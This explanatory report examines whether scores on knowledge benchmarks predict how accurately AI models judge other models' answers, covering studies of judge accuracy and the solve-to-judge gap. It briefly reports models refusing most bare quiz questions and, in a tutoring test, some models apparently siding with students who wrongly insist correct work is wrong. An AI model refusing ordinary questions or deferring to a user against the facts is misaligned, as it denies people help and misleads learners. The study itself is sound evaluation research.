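# Do factual knowledge tests show who can judge AI outputs?

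## What do knowledge benchmarks measure, and why are they used to choose judges?

Language models produce far more text than their developers can read, so developers leave much of the checking to judges. A judge is a person or an AI model that rates outputs or chooses the better of two. Developers use these verdicts to help decide which version of a model to release and which answers to use in further training. One way to choose a judge is by its score on a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that testers use to measure how much a model or a person knows.

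Suppose a company has built a chatbot that tutors chemistry students and needs to check ten thousand of its answers. A developer picks the model with the highest score on hard science questions in a public ranking and has it grade the answers. The developer is assuming that the score measures knowledge and that a model with more knowledge is a better judge. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right. The model may have scored well because the questions were in its training data, and even a model that knows chemistry may rate long, confident answers above correct ones.

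Some commercial rankings rely on the same inference. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a Decision Index for models that make decisions about résumés, invoices and other material. Two of its six parts are adapted knowledge benchmarks, but another checks whether a decision stays the same when testers move or reword the options.

### What the benchmarks ask

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is the oldest of the five benchmarks that matter most here. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Even this test requires more than recall. In one law question, a hermit buries an explosive charge in his driveway, behind a sign that warns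 off salesmen. A salesman ignores the sign and is injured, and the model must say whether he can recover damages. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts were estimated to get about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues removed 5,886 questions that most of eight small models could answer, added college-level science problems, and raised the number of options to as many as ten. The new test has 12,032 questions. They examined 120 mistakes by GPT-4o, then the best model on the test, and traced 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. An MMLU-Pro score therefore reflects reasoning as well as knowledge.

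GPQA, the "Google-proof" question-and-answer benchmark, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted access to the web answered 34% correctly. These figures come from the benchmark catalogue labindex, which also reports an expert score of 81.3% on "Diamond", the 198-question subset that most testers now use. Experts score higher on Diamond partly because the builders used experts' correct answers as one criterion for choosing its questions.

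The non-experts' result is directly relevant to judging, because picking one of four candidate answers with a search engine at hand is much like what a rater does when checking an AI's answer. These capable people had no training in the field, and they scored only nine points above guessing. A lack of knowledge can evidently make someone a very poor judge, but it doesn't follow that knowledge alone is enough to judge well.

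SimpleQA comes closest to a pure test of recall. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had failed to answer correctly. Each has a single answer that is meant to be indisputable. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). About a third of the answers are dates. Wei and colleagues left open whether skill at such questions carries over to writing long factual answers, a task much closer to answering short questions than judging is. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions, correcting wrong labels and balancing the topics.

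The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the five, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists supplied its 2,500 questions, and the organisers accepted only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The exam's rules exclude open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, so scores are not direct evidence of how well a model does such tasks.

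By late 2026, the older tests left leading models little room to improve. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU before the exam's organisers published their paper, and the benchmark tracker Codesota puts the best score on MMLU-Pro at about 91%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a separate ranking, no longer takes new models because scores have clustered near the top. In its last version, from September 2026, the models in first and fourth place differ by two questions out of 198, so the ranking gives a developer almost no basis for choosing a judge among the top models.

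The other two tests still separate models. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for its predecessor. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o had scored 2.7%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 68%, on a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions. The model got 78% of the reasoning questions right and 58% of the knowledge questions, so the best models' errors on this exam come more often from missing facts than from faulty reasoning. It is hard to say how long that gap will last, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to stay hard for years.

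A low score on a knowledge benchmark can reflect caution rather than lack of knowledge. When Epoch AI, a research group, ran *SimpleQA Verified* using only the bare questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI has since added an instruction that discourages declining, and retired the old scores. Safety rules can also lower scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scores 93% on GPQA Diamond if the questions it refuses pass to another model, but 56% if refusals count as wrong answers. Neither score is a good measure of how much science the model knows.

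A high score can also mislead. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, point out that published questions leak into training data and that a fixed list covers only what its makers thought to ask, so a high score doesn't imply broad knowledge. A judge of ten thousand answers also needs to be more consistent than a candidate in an exam. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models tasks that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and close variants. Most of these concerns are about what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

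### How models and people give verdicts

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with instructions and the output under review. It writes its verdict as text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual forms. The judge may give a single score, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It may answer yes or no, for instance on whether an article supports a given sentence, or make a pairwise choice, for instance between two summaries of the same article, with or without the option of a tie. The survey reports that AI judges agree with people more closely on pairwise choices than on scores, and that small changes in the prompt can shift the verdicts.

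A rubric divides the verdict into specific written criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an AI judge grades answers about long professional documents this way, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion.

A reward model is a different kind of judge, which in its basic form gives an answer a score but no reasons. Developers train a language model on many pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, until it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. Usually, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would choose one over the other. Developers then use the scores to train another model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

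Knowledge benchmarks depend on AI judges. Wei and colleagues had a ChatGPT model mark SimpleQA answers using a reference answer, which is a correct answer shown to the judge together with the output. They read 300 of its gradings and disagreed with two. Humanity's Last Exam used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark answers to questions that leading models of its generation mostly got wrong. A judge that is given the right answer can apparently do this work with little knowledge of its own. The developer with the chemistry tutor has no reference answers to supply, which is why it seemed right to select a judge for its knowledge.

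Human raters mostly come through crowd-work platforms or contracting firms. Clients screen them by credentials, by a qualifying quiz, or by a trial batch in which a candidate's ratings have to match those of the client's own staff. Benchmark builders use similar checks. Humanity's Last Exam required reviewers to hold a graduate degree in their field. For SimpleQA, a second worker answered each question without seeing the first worker's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched. A degree and a quiz are both evidence of what a person knows, so a client who relies on them alone is inferring judging ability from knowledge, as a developer does when choosing an AI judge by its score on a knowledge benchmark. A trial batch tests the ratings themselves, as do the benchmarks that researchers have begun to build for AI judges.

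### What counts as a right verdict

A correctness judgement is a verdict on whether an output is true or solves the problem, for example whether "Michio Sugeno" is the right answer to the award question. The verdict is right if it matches the answer key. Answer keys contain some errors. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, including one that asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, although the car had appeared there in two different years. Still, the standard is clear, and a tester can apply it to thousands of verdicts with little effort.

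A quality judgement, meaning a verdict on how good a piece of work is, has no answer key. An example is deciding which of two summaries of a news article is better. Testers usually rely on expert agreement and count a verdict as right if it matches what most qualified people would choose. Sometimes they can instead wait for a later outcome, such as whether a proposed experiment works when someone runs it. The two standards can give different results, since a panel may admire a research plan that then fails. Relying on expert agreement also limits what a test can show. If experts agree with one another on 75% of pairs, a judge that matches a given expert 75% of the time may be as good as the experts, and the test can't easily show whether it is better.

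A value judgement is a verdict on what is right, acceptable, safe or worth wanting. No answer key settles whether a chatbot should help a worried parent read a teenager's private messages, and expertise carries less authority on such questions than it does in chemistry. Outcomes help only after someone decides which outcomes are good. In practice, testers compare the verdict with the majority view of some group or with a company's written policy, and choosing the group or policy is itself a value judgement. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios do have an answer key, but it records widespread moral intuitions. A model that does well on them has learned what most people would say, which is a kind of factual knowledge, but it could still handle contested cases badly.

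### Correlation, rank correlation and kappa

Most of the evidence on knowledge and judgement consists of correlations. For example, five models might score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on a knowledge test and, in the same order, 60, 64, 66, 75 and 70% on judge accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the answer key, the expert label or the later outcome. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, when they lie exactly on a falling line, through 0, when they have no straight-line relation, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line. For these five models it is about 0.85.

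Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the sizes of the gaps between them. The order is the same in both columns except that the top two models are swapped, so the usual formula (Spearman's) gives 0.9. Both correlations are high, and a researcher could fairly report that knowledge predicts judging ability. But a developer who picks the model with the best knowledge score gets the second-best judge, five points behind the best. Knowledge scores can correlate strongly with judging ability across a wide range of models and still lead to a poor choice among the top few, which are the ones developers usually choose from.

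Agreement needs a correction of its own. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves everything matches the key 90% of the time and has detected nothing. A second judge catches 8 of the 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 8 of the 90 right ones, so it also scores 90%. Cohen's kappa tells them apart by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

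Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge gave the same numbers of approvals and rejections at random. It is 90% for the judge that approves everything, so that judge's kappa is 0. The second judge approves 84 answers and rejects 16, so its chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or about 77%, and its kappa is about 0.56. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Giordano and Razniewski used both kinds of figure to choose a judge, without consulting a knowledge ranking. They needed a model to decide whether a set of passages supported, contradicted or left open a factual statement, so they tested seven candidates on that task. They chose Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model from Google, over several larger ones. It was cheap, its 80% agreement with human labels was among the best results, and its average kappa with the other six models was 0.721. The human comparison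 covered only 200 items, and the kappa compares models with one another, so any mistake the seven shared would have counted as agreement.

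## Do models that answer more questions correctly also judge answers better?

Most studies of this question test each model's knowledge on the same questions it will judge, rather than on a separate benchmark. They then compare its judge accuracy with its solver accuracy, the share of those questions it answers correctly. Solver accuracy should predict judging better than a general quiz score can, because it covers exactly the facts and skills the judge needs. A developer who has only a GPQA or MMLU-Pro ranking should therefore expect a weaker relationship between that ranking and judge accuracy than these studies report for solver accuracy.

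### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test of how well models judge correctness, from hard questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question, which gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge (from MMLU-Pro), 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge gains little by favouring the more polished one.

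Each judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order of the answers can sway an AI judge. Its judgment counts as correct if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, which fits only a judge that picks the same answer in both orders for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 33% is therefore poor, but not necessarily worse than guessing.

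Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Solver, all | Judge, all | Solver, coding | Judge, coding | Solver, maths | Judge, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
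| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

Across all the questions, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, with a correlation of 0.99. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated, but four models are very weak evidence for that. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and Llama judged only one more pair correctly than GPT-4o, out of 350. The prompt also told each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, so solving was already part of the judging task.

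The totals also don't show how the results differ by subject. In coding, all four models solved problems more often than they picked the correct program out of two, by 14 to 38 points, but in mathematics all four did better as judges, by 2 to 27 points. (The published table gives Llama 63.3% as a maths solver, which is impossible with 56 questions. It seems to swap Llama's maths and reasoning scores, so the table above switches them back.) Tan and colleagues suggest that errors in maths are easier to spot than errors in code. GPT-4o was the third-best maths solver of the four but the best maths judge, although one pair is worth about two points, so small gaps mean little.

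*Hard2Verify* (2025) also found that models judged mathematics more accurately than they solved it. Three leading models checked their own solutions to open-ended problems step by step, and their verdicts matched those of human experts more often than their steps had been correct. A judge that approved every step would match the experts on exactly the share of steps that were correct, so the result shows only that the models caught some of their own errors, not that they were good at catching them.

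Extra thinking time helped JudgeBench judges much more with reasoning than with knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini has the same stored knowledge at every effort level. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge pairs. The reasoning model o1-preview likewise beat GPT-4o by 26 points on reasoning pairs and 16 on knowledge pairs. Thinking longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, so missing facts probably limited these judges' accuracy on the knowledge pairs. If so, a knowledge benchmark should be more useful for choosing a judge of factual answers than for choosing a judge of arguments or code.

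Judge rankings also depend on which model wrote the answers. On the pairs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged better than GPT-4o, by 64.3% to 56.6%. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude's own answers, Claude fell to 44.8% and GPT-4o led with 53.9%, though neither model's knowledge had changed. Models have trouble telling their own right answers from their wrong ones on questions they answer inconsistently, so part of any judge ranking depends on which model's mistakes are in the test.

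Newer models make few errors on JudgeBench. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges and reports that, excluding ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on 96.4% of pairs and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83.8%. The gap was much smaller on MT-Bench, where a verdict counts as right if it matches people's preferences between chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% there and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.9%. People disagree about such preferences, so judges may not be able to score much above 85%. Still, models can evidently get much better at judging correctness without improving as much at judging quality.

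### How tight should the link be?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derived a formula for the relationship. They assume that a judge without a reference answer works out its own answer and approves the one in front of it if the two match. Let *c* be the share of questions the judge solves and *k* the number of possible answers. The judge then approves right answers at the rate *c*. It approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, which happens at the rate (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options. The probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half, is

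½ × [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)]

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. With four options, the formula predicts a score of about 0.75 for a judge that solves 62.6% of the questions. Claude Sonnet solved that share of GPQA Diamond and scored 0.735 as a judge. Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit because a judge often makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging, so wrong answers look right to it. The formula doesn't apply where checking is easier than solving, for example when a wrong unit reveals an error.

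Models tend to judge answers better in subjects where they answer more questions correctly. Chen and colleagues tested four open models from three developers. None solved more than 21% of a set of research-level maths questions with five options, and all were at or near chance when judging answers to those questions. On factual questions, the models solved 33% to 80%, and their judging scores were between 0.67 and 0.80.

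Solving accuracy is a much weaker guide to judging ability when comparing models than when comparing easy and hard subjects, and it can be nearly useless for choosing between two models in the same subject. DeepSeek-V4-flash was the best solver and the best judge on both GPQA and the factual questions, but on both tasks the three small models ranked in the opposite order as judges than as solvers. On the factual questions, MiMo 7B solved 42% and scored 0.67 as a judge, while Qwen 7B solved 33% and scored 0.77. The rank correlation across the four models is 0.2 on each task. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet separately and found a similar reversal. Haiku solved more of the factual questions (63% against 57%) but was the worse judge (0.63 against 0.74). The samples are small, with a few hundred answers per task, so some of these reversals could be noise.

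### Writing good answers and recognising them

When a model judges the quality of answers that have no answer key, its judging can't be compared with how often it answers correctly. The nearest substitute is the quality of its own answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, asked whether models that write better answers are better at picking the better of two answers. They call the match between these two abilities generation-evaluation consistency.

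Generation-evaluation consistency is the rank correlation between how models rank as writers and how they rank as judges. One model serves as the oracle, and its preferences count as correct. The oracle compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rates rank the models as writers. Each model then judges pairs that the oracle has already judged, and its agreement with the oracle, measured by kappa, determines its rank as a judge.

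With GPT-4o as the oracle and 15 models, the correlation between performance as an assistant and as a judge was 0.84 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 fairly open-ended requests, and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder and more technical ones. Liu and colleagues based a benchmark on this correlation, AlignEval, which ranks models as assistants by testing them only as judges.

Those correlations depend on discarding over half the pairs. GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders, and Liu and colleagues removed the pairs on which it contradicted itself (58.3% for AlpacaEval and 50.7% for Arena-Hard). With all the pairs kept, the correlations fall to 0.74 and 0.79. Removing verdicts that GPT-4o was more or less guessing at is reasonable, but many of the discarded pairs were presumably close calls, which a developer comparing two good versions of a chatbot will often have to judge.

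A more serious objection is that GPT-4o decided both rankings. A model that writes like GPT-4o will tend to win GPT-4o's comparisons, and it will probably share GPT-4o's preferences when it judges, so some of the correlation may come from resemblance to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 15 models as the oracle and got generally much lower figures, though Llama 3 70B still gave about 0.9 on Arena-Hard. Weaker oracles are noisier, which would explain the drop, but this check doesn't rule out shared preferences. AlignEval's results show signs of them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth of 23 judges when GPT-4o's preferences are the standard and first when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's are.

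### Scores on a separate quiz

Liu and colleagues also report a comparison closer to the developer's situation. They give the same 23 models' scores on MixEval, a quiz of multiple-choice and short-answer questions taken from existing benchmarks, and on HelpSteer3, which tests how well a model's judgments match human raters' preferences. They kept only the HelpSteer3 pairs in which people clearly preferred one answer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.87, so quiz scores are good for separating strong judges from weak ones. Among the eleven models with the best quiz scores, however, the correlation is only about 0.42. Correlations usually shrink when the models compared have similar scores (range restriction), but the quiz is still less useful to a developer choosing among these models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second on the quiz and eighth as a judge,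 while Qwen 2.5 72B ranked tenth on the quiz and third as a judge.

A study of Korean judging, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, found a similar pattern. Its builders wrote 90 questions on Korean topics, collected answers from 31 models, and had people rate them from 1 to 5. They then tested 20 models as judges. Scores on KMMLU, a Korean knowledge benchmark, accounted for 68% of the variation between models when they rated single answers and 65% when they chose between two. RewardBench, a test of judging in English, did better, at 72% and 81%. So a test of judging in the wrong language predicted Korean judging better than a test of knowledge in the right one. (*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports somewhat weaker correlations between knowledge and the judging of safety.)

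Larger models tend to do better at everything, which could produce a correlation even if Korean knowledge didn't help with judging. The Korean study therefore removed the part of each score that model size could predict. General ability in Korean then added almost nothing to predictions of judging ability, while RewardBench scores still helped. The sample is too small for this analysis to be strong evidence by itself, but individual cases are consistent with it. Command R+ and Mixtral 8x22B both scored 47.84% on KMMLU, but Command R+ was 17 points worse as a judge. Qwen1.5 72B scored higher than either on KMMLU but was 21 points worse than Mixtral as a judge. Most of that gap came from rating single answers, where Qwen matched the human ratings only 15% of the time, about half the rate of random guessing. It was only 9 points behind at choosing between two answers, so its main weakness seems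 to have been using the rating scale.

The study also gave judges pairs of answers to science and maths questions. Llama 3.1 405B chose correctly on 77% of pairs from MMLU but 59% of pairs from GPQA, as you'd expect if judges struggle to judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. That doesn't explain the results for four reward models, which scored 73% to 81% on the MMLU pairs but only 10% to 27% on the GPQA pairs. A judge that didn't know the answers would get about 50%, so these models must have rewarded some feature that was more common in the wrong answers.

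Direct comparisons of current models' judging performance with their MMLU-Pro or GPQA scores seem to be rare, but *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) includes one. Nemotron 3 Super's published scores were 83.7% on MMLU-Pro and 79.2% on GPQA, against 76.6% and 67.3% for LLaDA 2.1 flash. Their overall scores as judges differed by only 0.01. However, the developers measured the benchmark scores under different conditions, so the real gap in knowledge may be smaller.

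Scoring conventions can create gaps as large as that. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond when they excluded the questions on which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% when they counted those questions as failures. Models tend to run out of space on questions they can't solve, so excluding those questions makes a model look like a more capable judge than it is.

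### When the stronger model is the worse judge

Model size is a rough guide to how many facts a model has stored, but several studies have found small models that judge better than much larger ones. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments with human labels. On one test set, Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), agreed with 70.1% of the labels, while DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, agreed with 64.8%. On a second test set both agreed with 72%, and on a third the smaller model led by 8 points.

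Yang and colleagues then trained another 8-billion-parameter model to judge. It first learned to apply a written rubric, and was then rewarded for ignoring the order, length and formatting of answers and for giving consistent verdicts whether it scored answers singly or in pairs. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, ahead of Qwen2.5 72B's 72.8%, though the larger model kept a narrow lead on the second test set. The training taught habits of judging and probably few new facts, so the gain is good evidence that judging depends partly on something a knowledge benchmark doesn't measure.

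JudgeBench seems to offer an even more extreme example. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as an ordinary judge. Much of that gap may come from the scoring rule. A reward model rates each answer separately, so reversing the order of the answers can't change its verdict, and it would score 50% by guessing.

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the most striking examples among more recent models of weaker models judging better than stronger ones. It used records and reports from AI research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find, and planted one specific flaw in each, such as a claim that its source doesn't support. A judge scored the original and the flawed version separately and was right if it gave the original the higher score. In detecting flawed reasoning, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 45.7%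 of the time, compared with 24.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. In judging the quality of the final reports, GPT-5-mini was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the larger GPT-5.4, and Qwen3 32B was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Qwen3 235B.

The ranking may partly reflect how finely each model spreads its scores, because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that gave both versions 8 out of 10 got no credit, and Qwen3 32B scored zero on flawed reasoning. The ranking also changed with the type of flaw. In detecting misuse of search tools, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 53.0% and GPT-OSS-120B 27.3%. The judging procedure mattered about as much as the model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the reasoning one step at a time instead of as a whole, its accuracy rose from 24.1% to 55.4%, level with GPT-5.4 under the same procedure.

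Results in fact-checking are also mixed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges the same evidence about the same claims, and no judge came first on all three sets of claims. Among three Qwen models, the largest did best on one set and worst on another. Judges have less need for stored knowledge when they are given the evidence.

The newest models show the same gap between solving and judging. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen of them on 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems. They then checked students' solutions, and when a solution contained an error, every model identified the faulty step at least 90% of the time, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest solver. This was an easy test, because the errors were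 of only two kinds and were almost always in the first or second step.

Models had more trouble with correct work that the student insisted was wrong. The share of these solutions that a model confirmed as correct ranged from 46.5% to 98.5%, and solver accuracy predicted it poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second as a solver, with 95.5%, but seventh here, with 78.0%, barely ahead of Luna's 76.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth as a solver and eleventh here. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how often the models would reject correct work if the student asked neutrally, so it's unclear how much of this was deference to the student. Whatever the cause, a tutor needs to judge these cases correctly, and ranking models by solver accuracy would have been a misleading way to choose one.

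The choice of judge can matter less when there are reference answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark trivia answers against reference answers. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed closely with human markers. But the much smaller Mistral 7B ranked the nine models that had taken the quiz about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, and so did a simple program that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. Their errors were consistent enough to leave the order nearly unchanged.

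Current models are nearly interchangeable as judges of puzzle answers. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mark the same 1,540 answers, and any two of them agreed on 95% to 97% of the verdicts. Switching judges changed each model's score by at most 1.6 points. The paper concluded that judge quality had levelled off and kept the older Claude model as its main judge. However, agreement between the judges can't reveal mistakes that all three made.

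## Does knowing the answer to a question make a model judge answers to it correctly?

Comparing different models can't fully answer this question, because a model that knows more usually differs in other ways too, such as how well it follows instructions. A more direct test is to take one model and compare its verdicts on questions it can answer with its verdicts on questions it can't. Its judge accuracy has a part for each:

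judge accuracy = P(knows) × P(right verdict | knows) + P(does not know) × P(right verdict | does not know)

P(knows) is the share of questions whose answers the model knows, and P(right verdict | knows) is its judge accuracy on those questions. Suppose a model judges correctly 80% of the time when it knows the answer and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it knows 70% of the answers, its judge accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%. Raising its knowledge to 90% increases its judge accuracy only to 77%. The model would gain slightly more from using its existing knowledge better. If it still knew 70% of the answers but judged correctly 90% of the time when it knew them, its judge accuracy would be 78%.

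A knowledge benchmark estimates P(knows), but it doesn't directly measure the other two rates, which have to come from experiments on judging.

### The solve-to-judge gap

A model can solve a problem and still choose the wrong answer when judging answers to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, define the solve-to-judge gap as the share of solved questions on which this happens. In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5 7B got 10 when it solved the problem itself. As a judge, it approved an answer of 4, which came from halving the x-coordinate instead of doubling it, and marked the answer of 10 as wrong.

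Sun and colleagues tested four general-purpose models and eight models trained as judges. Each judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The main text gives a range of 14.9% to 35.2% for the gap, and the detailed results give averages of 13.9% to 37.3%.

These results supply the values for the formula. The table shows percentages for the four general-purpose models on MMLU-Pro. The "R1-distilled" models are Qwen models that learned to reason from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Sun and colleagues didn't report accuracy on unsolved questions, but it can be calculated from the other figures if those figures all cover the same questions.

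| Model | Questions solved | Right verdicts, solved questions | Right verdicts, unsolved questions | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy with the true answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.7 | 66.3 | about 57 | 62.1 | 78.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 61.1 | 71.9 | about 50 | 63.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.7 | 75.5 | about 59 | 70.9 | 95.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 81.6 | 83.2 | about 60 | 78.9 | 94.3 |

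Qwen2.5 7B was only nine percentage points more likely to judge an answer correctly when it could solve the question itself. The R1-distilled 32B model solved 29 points more of the questions than Qwen2.5 7B and was 17 points more accurate as a judge. Solving more questions accounts for only 3 to 7 of those 17 points, depending on which model's rates are used in the calculation. Most of the difference arose because the 32B model was a better judge on the questions it could solve than the 7B model was on the ones it could solve. Some of that may still reflect knowledge, since the 32B model probably knew its answers more reliably.

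A model can also solve a multiple-choice question by luck, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Qwen2.5 7B solved 32% of the GPQA questions, which have four options. A model that knew 9% of the answers and guessed the rest would do about as well, so Qwen may have guessed most of its correct answers. Its gap of 44.5% on GPQA is therefore poor evidence that it failed to use what it knew. Luck matters much less on MATH, which has no answer options, but the same model still misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved. By the formula, it was right about 66% of the time on those problems and 68% of the time on the ones it hadn't solved, so being able to solve a maths problem gave it no visible advantage in judging answers to it.

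Sun and colleagues also put the true answer in the prompt. Averaged over the three sets of questions, this raised judge accuracy to about 95% for the 32-billion-parameter models and to between 83% and 92% for the 7-billion-parameter ones. They conclude that a model's ability to solve questions limits its ability to judge answers. But the true answer also helped on questions the models could already solve. If it had helped Qwen2.5 32B only on the MMLU-Pro questions it couldn't solve, the model's accuracy could have reached at most 82%, but it reached 95%. Evidently the model could often have found the answer but hadn't done so when it judged. Sun and colleagues attribute this to models solving problems less well when the prompt asks them to evaluate someone else's answer.

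To narrow the gap, they trained Qwen2.5 7B to solve each problem before judging it. The model earned half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. (For tasks with no answer key, such as creative writing, a separate reward model rated the solution.) After training on 20,000 pairs of answers, its average gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced the gap to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution widened it to 44.5% and made the model a worse judge than before training. Training a model to solve problems evidently doesn't make it use its solutions when it judges. Some of the improvement could come from the new prompt, because the untrained model wasn't told to solve the problem first.

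### Judges that approve too many answers

A model can seem to judge better on questions it knows without using that knowledge. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models as judges on 21 tasks, including the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, school maths problems and comparisons of chatbot answers. Three other models, mostly weaker, answered 100 questions per task, and each judge marked every answer as correct or incorrect. Lin and colleagues scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's approvals that were right with the share of right answers it approved. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89 out of 100 on questions it could answer itself and 33 on the rest.

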